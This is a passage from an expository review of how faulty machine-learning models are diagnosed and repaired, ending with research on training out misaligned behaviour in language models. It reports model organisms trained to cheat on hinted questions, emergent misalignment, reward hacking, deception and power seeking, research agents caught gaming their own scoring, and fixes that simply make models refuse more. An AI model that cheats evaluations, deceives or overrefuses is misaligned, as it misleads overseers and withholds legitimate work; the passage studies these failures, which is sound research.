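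Two of the bugs in the collection show how trained models complicate a repair. In one, TensorFlow's function for resizing images gave different results from other common libraries. According to the Stack Overflow answer, the function would stay as it was because changing it would break models already trained with it. In the other, a program gave different results under two versions of TensorFlow. The fix was to add a line of code whose output the program never used, but which shifted the random numbers back to those of the old version. This restored the old results but didn't show that they were better than the new ones.

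Machine learning issues also take longer to resolve, according to *Comparative analysis of real issues in open-source machine learning projects* (Lai, Simmons and colleagues, 2024), which compared 147 of them with 147 other issues from open-source projects that apply AI. The median difference was 14 days, but the fixes were not significantly larger. The researchers had expected diagnosis and retraining to cause delays, but their data can't confirm this because they include only the date each issue closed, and an issue can also stay open for weeks because nobody is working on it. The size of a fix may also not reflect the work involved, since a developer who solves a problem by retraining may not change any code.

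### Repair work in current projects

The 2019 and 2020 catalogues describe people who built and trained their own networks. Developers who build products on a finished language model never choose layer dimensions, but they can make new kinds of mistakes. *When Agents Fail*, a 2026 study of agent software, includes categories for faulty prompts and for programs that misread a model's output, neither of which appears among the five headings above.

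Adnan and colleagues captured part of this shift in a random sample of closed issues from 2020 to 2025, with 25 from each of four projects: TensorFlow, the model-building library scikit-learn, the model-management tool MLflow, and AutoGPT, a program in which a language model works towards a goal in steps. Of the 28 AI issues that needed changes outside production code, five involved rewriting prompts, three involved the data and three involved the training settings. In one AutoGPT issue, the developers redesigned the prompts and adjusted the context the model received, without changing the production code.

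Library versions still cause problems. Seven of the 28 issues needed an update to a library or to the software that drives the chips, and ten needed a change to the environment in which the program or its tests run. Those 28 made up 44% of the 64 AI issues. Of the 18 issues unrelated to AI, 83% needed changes to production code only. These samples are small, and the true share for AI issues could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to 56%.

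The study also counted four activities that its authors consider specific to AI:

- Developers measured a model's performance, or its use of memory and computing time, in 22 issues.
- They adjusted settings and retrained in nine.
- They changed training data in six.
- They inspected a model's structure to understand its output in four.

Developers measured a model's performance most often while working out a solution. The researchers linked measurement to that stage in 11 issues, and to verifying the finished fix in only two. The public record is incomplete, so some checks may be missing from it.

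Randomness was an explicit obstacle to verification in only four issues. Developers used a statistical test in three of them and repeated runs in the fourth. The paper lists six more issues in which developers used repeated runs or statistical tests to check that a fix held up on larger data or across many machines. That count is less reliable, because the example given is an MLflow issue whose title is about a slow-loading web page, which has little to do with a model's accuracy. Developers in these projects do use repeated runs, but there is no good evidence that they do so often.

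The sample contains only closed issues, so it cannot provide a success rate. It leaves out failures that developers gave up on and left open, and those that nobody reported. The researchers also did not check whether failures came back after the issues were closed. All four projects are open source, whereas the companies with the most capable models track their bugs in private, so public trackers contain little about how those companies repair a model. Rajbahadur and colleagues' account of patching an industrial model is a rare exception, and it comes from the team that did the work.

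### What teams watch once a system is running

In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 37 people in seven focus groups how they notice failures. The participants came from six organisations in banking, financial technology, e-commerce and industrial technology. They discussed real incidents in systems that use tables of data to make predictions, then act on them, for example by choosing what to show a customer.

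Six of the seven groups tracked the model's predictions, such as the share of cases it marks as positive. Five tracked the data the model received when making predictions, and four tracked the actions that followed. Tracking predictions is a convenient way to detect faults, since almost any upstream fault will eventually change them, but it doesn't identify the cause. In one group, an engineer saw a sharp drop in the number of predictions and traced it to an input that was arriving empty from another system. Another group discovered after a few months that a filter had been excluding a quarter of its data. A third spent two weeks tracing a rise in false alarms to a changed setting where the data came in.

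Teams already had much of the information that would have shortened these searches. They keep every version of their code and settings, but nobody had connected those records to the alerts, so an engineer who sees predictions shift has to find out by hand what changed. Only two groups had a map of how data flows through their system, and one of them used it to find a faulty filter immediately. Adding more alerts would not easily solve the problem, because two groups already had too many false ones, and one of those had learned to react only when several signals moved together.

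Five groups relied at least partly on people noticing that something looked wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool," one participant said. People can catch absurd outputs this way but may miss subtle ones. It also makes a fix hard to confirm, because a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody has looked.

Checking whether a system achieves its purpose is harder still, because acting on a prediction can hide whether it was right. If a bank blocks a payment as fraudulent, it never learns whether the payment was honest. Two groups dealt with this by deliberately not acting on predictions for a small share of cases. Two others could not do so, because of regulation or because the consequences of missing a case were too serious. These teams may be unable to measure whether a fix reduced wrong decisions.

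Leest and colleagues rated six of the seven groups below the most advanced level of monitoring, including four at an early stage, based on the participants' accounts and the tools they had in place. The sample was not random, so these proportions are weak evidence about industry as a whole. The incidents are more informative than the counts because they show that faults persisted for months in companies that were looking for them.

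### How professionals notice and handle bias

Four of the focus groups split their figures by segment, such as country or type of device, to work out why predictions had shifted. Bias testing uses the same technique, but splits the figures by groups of people. For *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt*, de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues (2024) questioned 22 professionals in June and July 2024 about how they notice and handle bias. Most worked on one of four projects, which involved translating sign language, modelling energy systems, using language models in education and recognising faces.

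Some participants noticed bias when a model's answers did not match reality, or when it worked better for some people than for others. Some found it by examining the training data or by testing the model on more varied cases. One participant's team learned the value of diversity when "our model only recognized actions performed by white people". A team can notice a failure that stark without a formal audit, but it will find a difference of five percentage points between groups only if someone decides in advance to measure it.

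Participants described technical remedies, including collecting more varied data, cleaning existing data, and retraining or adjusting the model. They also recommended more diverse teams and regular ethical reviews. Better data is not always available, and one participant said their team tried to balance its data but could not always do so. Another described the response to bias in a released product as crisis management, which meant making it very clear that the product was still in development. That may be honest and changes what users expect, but it does not change the model.

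The study lists practices but does not count how many people used each one or measure whether bias fell. Nineteen of the 22 participants were white and 15 were men, which could have affected the kinds of bias they noticed. The interviews show that developers look for bias and respond to it in various ways, but experiments and audits are needed to determine whether those responses work.

### Why companies do not use published repair methods

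Academic researchers have published dozens of methods that repair a trained network more or less automatically, some by adjusting only the few units that seem to cause the errors, but companies have not adopted them. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons, drawn from interviews with practitioners in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

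The first is a lack of confidence in the published results. Papers test their methods on different data under different conditions, so a developer cannot tell which method is best. Some papers use part of the test data to make the repair, or have no separate data for choosing among versions of it. A method can then score well because its repair was made or chosen using the same data it is tested on.

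Practitioners also worry that these methods are designed only to increase the number of correct answers. A repaired model might become less reliable on slightly noisy input, become less fair, or make mistakes that the old version did not. New mistakes can be worse than old ones even if there are fewer of them. Doctors who have used a diagnostic model for a year know where it tends to go wrong and can allow for it. After an update, they may keep trusting it in cases where it used to be right and now fails.

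Both worries are reasonable, and the second paper provides evidence for the first worry. It collected 36 methods to test but left out 19 because the researchers could not replicate them or adapt them to a common set-up. A company trying the published methods would probably have had the same problem with about half of them.

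## Experiments on repairing faulty models

Companies avoid published repair methods because they doubt the results and fear the side effects. Experiments can test both worries by comparing the same model before and after a repair. "Repair" can mean two things. Fault-locating tools look for a mistake in the program that trains a network, such as an unsuitable learning rate, which the developer then corrects before training again. Model-fixing methods change the trained network itself and leave the program as it was.

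### Finding faults in training code

Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, presented what they call the first fault locator for deep neural networks. It works by watching numbers during training. A network trains on small batches of examples. For each batch, it computes an output layer by layer, measures how wrong the output is (the loss), then works backwards through the layers adjusting the weights. The developer adds a routine that runs after every batch and makes these checks:

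1. On the way forward, it averages each layer's output before and after the activation function, the step that lets a layer respond in a non-linear way. It raises an alarm if the average is not a valid number, is zero too often, or has stayed the same for 50 batches.
2. It checks that the loss and the accuracy are valid numbers, and that the network is still improving.
3. On the way back, it runs the tests from step 1 on each layer's weights and on the latest changes to them.

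At the first alarm, DeepLocalize stops the training and reports the layer, the stage and the batch. In one example from Stack Overflow, a developer couldn't understand why a two-layer network was not learning. The network had the wrong loss function for classification, and both layers lacked activation functions. After about two seconds, DeepLocalize reported an error in the second layer during the backward pass. The developer would still have had to trace the error to the loss function, which is calculated just before that point.

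Wardat and colleagues tried the tool on 40 faulty programs. It detected a fault in 34 and located it in 21. The alarms already built into Keras detected 32 and located none, so the new tool's advantage was almost entirely in locating faults. Because every program was faulty, a tool that always raised an alarm would have detected all 40.

Later tests by other researchers were much less favourable. In *DeepFD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran DeepLocalize on 52 faulty programs. It raised an alarm on 69% of them but diagnosed only seven correctly and located the fault in five. They explain that strange numbers rarely first appear where the mistake is. They were promoting a rival tool and had to translate DeepLocalize's messages into lines of code by hand, which may have lowered its score, but that alone cannot explain a fall from 21 in 40 to 5 in 52.

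Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) had no tool of their own to promote when they compared four fault-finding tools in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*. They tested DeepDiagnosis but left out its predecessor, DeepLocalize, because DeepLocalize's messages do not identify a specific fault. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) added GPT-4, a language model from 2023, to the comparison. The test had 22 faulty programs, 13 with a planted fault and nine from Stack Overflow. The score is recall, the share of a program's faults that the tool names.

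A poorly performing network can often be fixed in several ways, so a tool can be right without naming the fault that the original developer fixed. To allow for this, the researchers changed each faulty network's settings one at a time, retrained each version ten times and kept the versions that performed at least as well as the known fix.

| Tool | How it works | Recall, known fix only | Recall, other fixes counted |
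|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Classifiers trained on runs with planted faults | 31% | 61% |
| Neuralint | Fixed rules applied to the code | 22% | 39% |
| UMLAUT | Rules applied to the code and the training run | 21% | 25% |
| DeepDiagnosis | Alarms during training | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-4 | Reads the code | 84% | 91% |

GPT-4's lead is large, but it made six or seven suggestions per program, and fewer than half of the fault types it named were correct. It probably was not just reproducing memorized Stack Overflow answers, because it did better on the planted faults (100%) than on the real ones (79%). However, some of the planted faults were in networks for well-known teaching datasets, and a language model's training data includes a great deal about the usual settings for those.

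Kim and colleagues also tested whether tools could repair the programs by changing up to 12 kinds of setting. They scored each repair by its improvement as a share of the known fix's improvement, so a score of 1 means it did as well as the known fix. Among 30 faulty models, the median score was 1.0 for GPT-4 and 0.18 for AutoTrainer, a dedicated repair tool. Trying settings at random scored 0.55. One program's fault lay partly in how its data was prepared, which was not among the 12 kinds of setting. Its accuracy stayed at 10% with every GPT model, while the known fix raised it to 99%.

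Testing a tool on planted faults can make it look more useful than it is. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) runs 18 quick checks on a model before training begins. One check replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for all the others stay the same. On 191 models of kinds not used in its development, the tool caught 78% of planted silent bugs, while a monitor that watches training caught 48%. It also found a real bug in a published image model, whose prediction for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch. But only three of 28 real bugs from Stack Overflow were of a kind that any check before training could catch.

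Faults in transformers, the design on which language models are built, can go undetected by tools that monitor the loss. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes one such fault in a widely used library. To save time, a function merged three sets of weights into one but left the originals in place. Fine-tuning then adjusted the originals, which the model no longer used. Training finished without an error but had no effect on the model's behaviour.

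The tool DEFault++ measures each component of a transformer separately and identifies the faulty component and the likely cause. In a study with 21 developers, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% without the tool to 83.3% with it. Repair rates are more useful than detection scores because they show whether a diagnosis helps developers fix the model, although this study was small and the tool's creators ran it.

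*Leveraging Data Characteristics for Bug Localization in Deep Learning Programs* (Manke, Wardat and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that compares a network's structure with its training data as training starts, for example to see whether the network has too few layers for colour images. The tool located 57 of 75 faults in the team's test. Neuralint located 17, or 23%, which is close to the 22% that Kim and colleagues measured, so the comparison was probably fair to Neuralint. However, the test involved nobody outside the team, and DeepLocalize's history is a reason to wait for an independent test.

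Newer tools use language models to interpret the results of checks. *DeepFix* (Seydou and Sharma, March 2026) describes a tool that starts with up to 80 conventional checks of the data and the model. Three language-model agents then work in parallel, one analyzing statistics about the data, one the check reports and one the saved model. A fourth agent combines their findings, searches the web for good practice and lists likely causes and fixes, ranked by severity and confidence.

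In a consulting project on measuring food waste from photographs, DeepFix found that 75% of the labels in the test set never occurred in the training set, and recommended splitting the data again. The flaw was serious and the remedy sensible, but the conventional checks had already detected the mismatch. Seydou and Sharma have so far tried the tool in interviews, demonstrations and this one project, and plan to compare it with other tools. There is no evidence yet that the agents' diagnoses are better than a developer's own reading of the same reports.

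### Three ways to alter a trained network

Once a network has finished training, a developer may want to correct its mistakes without redesigning the program. The largest comparison of methods for doing this is by You and colleagues, who tested 16 of them under the same conditions. All the tests used networks that classify images:

| Dataset | What the network identifies | Layers | Test images classified wrongly before repair |
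|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 8 | 2.1% |
| UTKFace | Faces, in two classes | 11 | 9.7% |
| CIFAR10 | Ten kinds of object | 42 | 13.8% |
| CIFAR10S | The same, with some images in grey | 69 | 34.5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 kinds of object | 249 | 28.3% |

The researchers divided each dataset into four parts. The network had been trained on the training images, and a separate repair set supplied extra examples for the methods that needed them. The researchers used a validation set to choose which repaired version to keep and the test set only for the final score. This addresses practitioners' complaint that some earlier papers reused test data to make repairs. The team ran each method three times on each dataset.

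Model-level methods adjust the whole network. Apricot, for example, trains about 20 copies of the network on different subsets of the training data. When the original gets an image wrong, some copies usually get it right. Apricot moves the original's weights towards those of the successful copies and away from those of the others. Training the copies is slow. Apricot took almost 14 hours on the small digit network and 227 hours on CIFAR10.

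Layer-level methods change particular layers or add to them. REASSURE relies on the fact that, in many networks, all the inputs within a small region go through the same linear calculation. It finds the region that contains a failing input and calculates a correction for it. It then adds a small patch network to make the correction and a second network to confine it to that region. This took 13 seconds on the digit network, but the method only works on networks with a certain arrangement of layers.

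Neuron-level methods look for the individual weights that cause a model's failures. Arachne calculates how strongly each weight affects the model's output on images it gets wrong and on images it gets right. It selects weights that have much more effect on the failures, then searches for better values by generating many candidates, keeping the best and recombining them.

### What the repairs fixed and what they broke

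Two of the study's measures show whether a repair is worth making:

repair rate = inputs wrong before and right after ÷ inputs wrong before

negative flip rate = inputs right before and wrong after ÷ all inputs

The repair-rate formula as printed divides by all inputs instead, which is inconsistent with the paper's reported results. Apricot's repair rate on MNIST was over 70%, but the original model misclassified only 2.1% of the test images, so no method could have repaired 70% of all the images. Dividing by the number of errors fits the results. Apricot raised accuracy by 1.18% of its original value, or about 1.16 percentage points, and broke 0.39% of the images. It must therefore have repaired about 1.55% of all the images, which is 74% of the 2.1% that were misclassified.

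Because the two rates have different denominators, a high repair rate can go with a loss of accuracy. If *e* is the share of inputs that were wrong at the start, then

change in accuracy = *e* × repair rate − negative flip rate.

Suppose that a network gets 1,000 of 10,000 inputs wrong. The table applies the average rates for each group of methods to this network.

| Methods | Average repair rate | Average negative flip rate | Errors fixed | New errors | Change in correct answers |
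|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level | 14.82% | 1.94% | 148 | 194 | −46 |
| Layer-level | 5.99% | 0.94% | 60 | 94 | −34 |
| Neuron-level | 7.32% | 1.72% | 73 | 172 | −99 |

This illustration combines averages and is not a result from any real network. The averages come from datasets with very different error rates, and *e* makes a large difference. At the model-level averages, a repair would gain more than it loses only if the network's initial error rate were above about 13%. In the experiments, model-level methods raised accuracy by an average of 0.17% of its original value, while layer-level methods lowered it by 0.50% and neuron-level methods by 1.01%.

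A method called Editable Training shows the same effect in practice. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10S, it corrected more than a third of the network's errors, or about 1,260 images, but caused the network to misclassify about 1,240 images it had previously got right. The network was about as accurate as before, although the repair rate alone would suggest a large improvement.

Some repairs did much better, such as HUDD, which raised accuracy on CIFAR10S by about 5%. HUDD groups the images the network got wrong by which parts influenced its output, then retrains the network on similar images from the repair set. But across the study, a method corrected more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases, and 10 of those 11 involved model-level methods. The methods that introduced the fewest new errors did so mainly by changing very little. GenMuNN, which makes small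 random changes to weights suspected of causing errors, introduced no new errors on four datasets but also fixed none.

The rate of 11 in 63 would be lower if it covered all 80 combinations of the 16 methods and five datasets, because the other 17 produced no usable repair. In 12, the method could not run or did not suit the network or dataset. In the other five, it ran but reduced accuracy by more than 10%, and the researchers classed the result as corrupted. All five involved model-level methods, so that group's averages leave out its worst outcomes.

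Results were also weaker on larger networks. Apricot's repair rate fell from over 70% on the 8-layer digit network to 2.62% on the 69-layer network for CIFAR10S, and on ImageNet it was one of the corrupted cases. Arachne corrected 0.34% of the errors on ImageNet. Because each dataset had only one network and the larger networks generally had harder tasks, the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of difficulty. Either way, success on handwritten digits is a poor guide to how a method will do elsewhere.

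### Effects on robustness and fairness

A repair can leave a network's accuracy unchanged and still affect how it behaves under attack. You et al. made tiny deliberate changes to the test images and measured the attack success rate, which is how often a correct answer became wrong. On MNIST, Apricot cut this rate by about 70%, to 23%. HUDD made networks easier to fool on every dataset, perhaps because it retrains them on a small number of failures. So although HUDD improved accuracy the most on CIFAR10S, it was the least suitable method for systems that someone might try to trick.

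To measure fairness, the researchers compared the network's true and false positive rates for two groups, such as people of different races in UTKFace. Most methods changed the gap between the groups only slightly. A layer-level method called 3M-DNN widened it the most, by 44%, from about 2.0 to 2.9 percentage points. A neuron-level method called INNER narrowed it the most, by 34%, to 1.3 points. These percentages are large because the original gap was small. The study used all 16 methods to correct wrong predictions, even CARE, which was designed partly to fix fairness faults. The results therefore don't show how well the methods work when developers use them to reduce bias.

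No method did well on every measure, so the researchers tried combining the old network's answers with those of the repaired one. In soft voting, the system averages the confidence that the two networks give to each possible answer. If the old network gives the right answer with high confidence and the repaired one gives a wrong answer with low confidence, the system chooses the right answer. Other versions first estimate how far to trust each network, for example by adding noise to the image and checking whether the answer changes.

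They tried five such techniques on five repaired networks and report similar trends in all five. In the case they show in detail, Apricot on UTKFace, the techniques reduced new errors, vulnerability to attack and unfairness, while accuracy stayed fairly high. A drawback is that the system has to run two networks for every input. The old network can also override the new one where the repair was correct, so making the system safer may undo some of the fixes.

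### From image classifiers to language models

All of these results concern networks that choose one label from a fixed list. Their errors are easy to count because each image has one correct label and the same network normally gives the same answer every time. A chatbot can word a correct answer in many ways, or give an answer that is half right. It may also answer differently on the next attempt, so a single change from right to wrong may be chance. Language models are also much larger, and people use one model for thousands of tasks, so a repair can do damage in many more places. You et al. leave language models to future work. We can't use their figures to predict how often a repair to a chatbot would succeed, but their method of counting old errors fixed and new errors made would be just as useful for chatbots.

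The nearest equivalent for language models is model editing, in which developers change a small part of the weights to replace a single fact. A well-known method is ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They scrambled the model's internal signal for a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, so that the model could no longer complete a sentence about where the tower is. They then restored the original signals one at a time and found that those in certain middle layers did the most to bring the answer back. ROME makes a small, calculated change to the weights in one of those layers, so that the signal for "Eiffel Tower" leads to "Rome" instead of "Paris".

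Early tests suggested that edits like this nearly always worked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) retested editing methods under more realistic conditions, using them to correct language models' wrong answers to questions. The success rate was 38.5%, compared with roughly 96% in earlier papers. A major reason was that the earlier tests supplied the correct preceding words as the model wrote its answer, so one wrong word could not lead to others. A real user cannot supply those words, because they are part of the answer.

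An edit should also change whatever follows from the new fact. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome should also say that it is in Italy. Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for such consequences in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) and found that leading methods did not change related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any method that edited the weights.

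Developers would usually need to correct more than one fact, but edits interfere with one another as they accumulate. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits one after another, the methods they tested failed badly. If a shop's refund chatbot has learned last year's deadlines, this evidence favours putting the current policy in the prompt over editing the model's weights.

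## Experiments on changing a language model's training to remove bad behaviour

If a shop's chatbot gives the wrong return deadline, the shop can put the right one in the prompt. But a habit of cheating or flattering can show up in thousands of different requests, so developers usually try to remove it with further training. To measure how well that works, researchers often use a "model organism", a model they have deliberately taught to misbehave, so that they know exactly what they are trying to remove.

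### Five ways to change the training

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), He, Jiang and colleagues taught two open models to cheat on multiple-choice questions. In 80% of the 2,000 training examples, the question included a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a claim that a senior researcher had endorsed it, and the sample answer followed the hint. After training, the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, switched to the hinted option on 70.3% of the questions that it answered correctly without a hint.

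The most direct remedy is to add corrective examples. A study by He and colleagues used 1,000 new questions with misleading hints, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Fine-tuning on these examples makes each token of those answers more probable. Because the examples contain only good answers, they don't train the model to recover once it has started on a bad one.

Filtering removes harmful examples from the data before the model learns from them. If the model has already learned from them, the developer has to train it again on the filtered data. Unlearning is meant to make this unnecessary by training the finished model to assign the harmful examples a lower probability.

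Developers can change the reward without writing example answers. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question and each receives a score *r*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*, where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. In an experiment by He and colleagues, the model answered each question four times, scoring +1 for the right option and −1 for the one suggested by a hint. If one answer is right and three follow the hint, the right one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. If all four follow the hint, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

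Developers can also train on adversarial cases, inputs chosen because they bring out the failure. PEARL, a method developed by He and colleagues, saves bad answers from the cheating model and cuts them off at random points. The model under repair must continue from there and is rewarded for getting back to the right answer.

Finally, developers can change the instructions that accompany the training examples. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leave it out afterwards. For example, if the training examples contain code that works only on the tests provided, they request that kind of code in the prompt. They hope the model learns to write such code only when asked. In four settings, this reduced the learning of unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the learning of useful skills.

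### How to tell whether a fix worked

A sound test needs a control model. GPT-OSS-20B already followed misleading hints 26.1% of the time before it was trained to cheat, so that training accounts for only part of the 70.3%. Ideally, a second control receives the same amount of further training without the fix, because any extra training can change a model. The test should also include held-out scenarios, since a model might learn to ignore one kind of hint and still follow another.

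Unlearning shows why a test must also check for side effects. After unlearning, the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, stopped choosing the hinted option, and its cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%. But it also answered only 0.7% of the hinted questions correctly.

Developers often train a model again after fixing it, so the last check is whether the fix survives. He and colleagues trained the repaired models further on either ordinary reasoning examples unrelated to hints or more examples of cheating. The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B.

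| Fix | Right after the fix | After 6,000 reasoning examples | After 2,000 examples of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective examples | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| Changed reward (GRPO) | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The last column is a harsh test because its examples teach the model to cheat again. The original model had reached 70.3% after 2,000 examples, so the fixes seem to have left some resistance. The reasoning examples are more revealing because they didn't encourage cheating, yet training on them roughly doubled the cheating rate of each fixed model. The rate still stayed well below the ordinary model's 26.1%.

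PEARL's early lead rests on few questions. The test had 200, and the model answered fewer than 60% of them correctly without a hint, so a rate of 2.0% means two or three questions. On Qwen3-4B, corrective examples held up better than PEARL against 2,000 examples of cheating. GRPO alone failed on that model, leaving the cheating rate at 74.8%, probably because the model followed hints so consistently that the answers in each group differed too little for the training to use. A short round of corrective examples beforehand solved this problem.

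He and colleagues also gave GPT-OSS-20B a broader fault by training it on examples that led it to give harmful answers to 29.5% of ordinary questions. No single cue triggered the behaviour, so the team could not write examples aimed at it and used general safety examples instead. These cut the rate to 3.8%, but it rose to 14.8% after the model was trained on 18,000 more of the harmful examples. With PEARL, the rate fell to 1.0% and stayed below 2%.

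### Fixes for ten measurable failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, looked for fixes to ten failures that small open models already had.

| Failure | What the model does | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
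| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it otherwise treats as false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes about them | Olmo-3-7B |
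| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Pursues a stand-in for the goal and not what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, working for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip and tried to improve on the score. They could not use test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

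Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are evaluations that give a score between 0 and 1. The researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score).

A rise from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 75% of the gap to 1.0. The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares across the benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve.

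The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked on the project. On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

The winning fix for deception, for example, starts by recording the model's answers to neutral questions. It then trains the model to give the same answers when a user offers a tip for agreeing or includes a false statement in the request. A model trained only on false statements might learn to contradict everything, so the data pairs each false statement with a true one in identical wording. Other examples include harmless formatting instructions, so that the model does not learn to ignore instructions altogether. The training set has only about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

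This fix closed 82% of the gap on its benchmarks but did less well in Petri, a broader automated audit. In Petri, another AI model invents a scenario, talks to the target model over several turns and rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is worst. The deception score fell from 7.5 to 5.7, so the model still behaved badly in many conversations. A fix for prompt injection lowered the prompt injection score much more, from 8.7 to 2.1.

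For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the human proposals averaged 20%. The agents had an advantage, because each of their winning methods was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise a proposal after seeing its score. A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result. They usually cheated by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score.

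Scores on instruction-following fell for all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, although Anthropic describes the fixes as not degrading the models' capabilities. The fix for reward hacking also lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. The agents had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, but the instruction-following test had just 200 prompts, so a method would fail it only if the score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. Each fall in instruction-following was within the margin of error, but if the fixes had no effect on it, some of the ten scores should have risen.

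Success also depended on having several good measurements of each failure. When a team of agents worked on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap and widened it by 11.9%. In a similar experiment on jailbreaks, many of the highest-scoring methods simply made the model refuse more requests. This raised scores on one benchmark so much that the methods the researchers rejected for causing too many refusals of harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for the methods they accepted.

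Some failures have no adequate benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much safety research involves judgements that people find hard to check. Automated research on such problems could produce a convincing case for a fix that contains a serious error nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues' results do not count against this argument, because they deliberately chose failures they could score.

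Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not gone through most of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, found a set of about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the released Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to choose among more than 50 solutions, so this comparison probably makes its result look better than it is. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their fixes would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

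### When narrow bad training spreads

The broad fault in He and colleagues' experiment was based on emergent misalignment, an effect discovered in 2025. If developers fine-tune a model on insecure code, it may start praising dictators or giving dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to programming. The code's apparent purpose matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the broad misconduct disappeared when the training prompts presented the same code as material for a security course.

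OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the same spread after training on bad advice in many subjects. It also found that fine-tuning the insecure-code model on just 200 good examples fully suppressed the misconduct, which looked like an easy fix.

That result depends on which questions the test contains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with up to 10,000 good examples. The repaired GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to the standard questions. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to answer as Python text, a format that resembled the original training. Harmful answers became about ten times as common but still made up only 0.41% of answers. Some of the tendency had survived, though the repair had probably removed most of it.

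Mixing good examples in with the bad ones from the start was much less effective. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 22.3% of the questions with the coding instruction. It did so for fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, so a developer who ran only the standard test would have missed nearly all of the problem.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that good data can bring out a bad tendency. In one harmless demonstration, they told a model to reply only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. But when the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

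Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the first set of lists, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so German could go with either one. Training tends to link German to the task, and the tendency stays hidden in ordinary conversation. The extra lists contain the same task without any trace of German, so training links German to the name instead. Removing the name from the original lists eliminated the effect.

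The same thing happened with examples of cheating on a stated scoring rule, which the researchers paired with an inoculation prompt. A model trained on these examples alone gave harmful answers to 6.7% of questions under that prompt, about the same as an untrained model. The rate rose to 15.7% for a model trained on a set of the same size in which 80% of the examples were good. The rate under a normal prompt did not change. A developer filtering training data may therefore test a suspicious batch on its own, find it harmless, and then mix it with ordinary examples that trigger its harmful effect.

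### Misconduct learned from cheating in training

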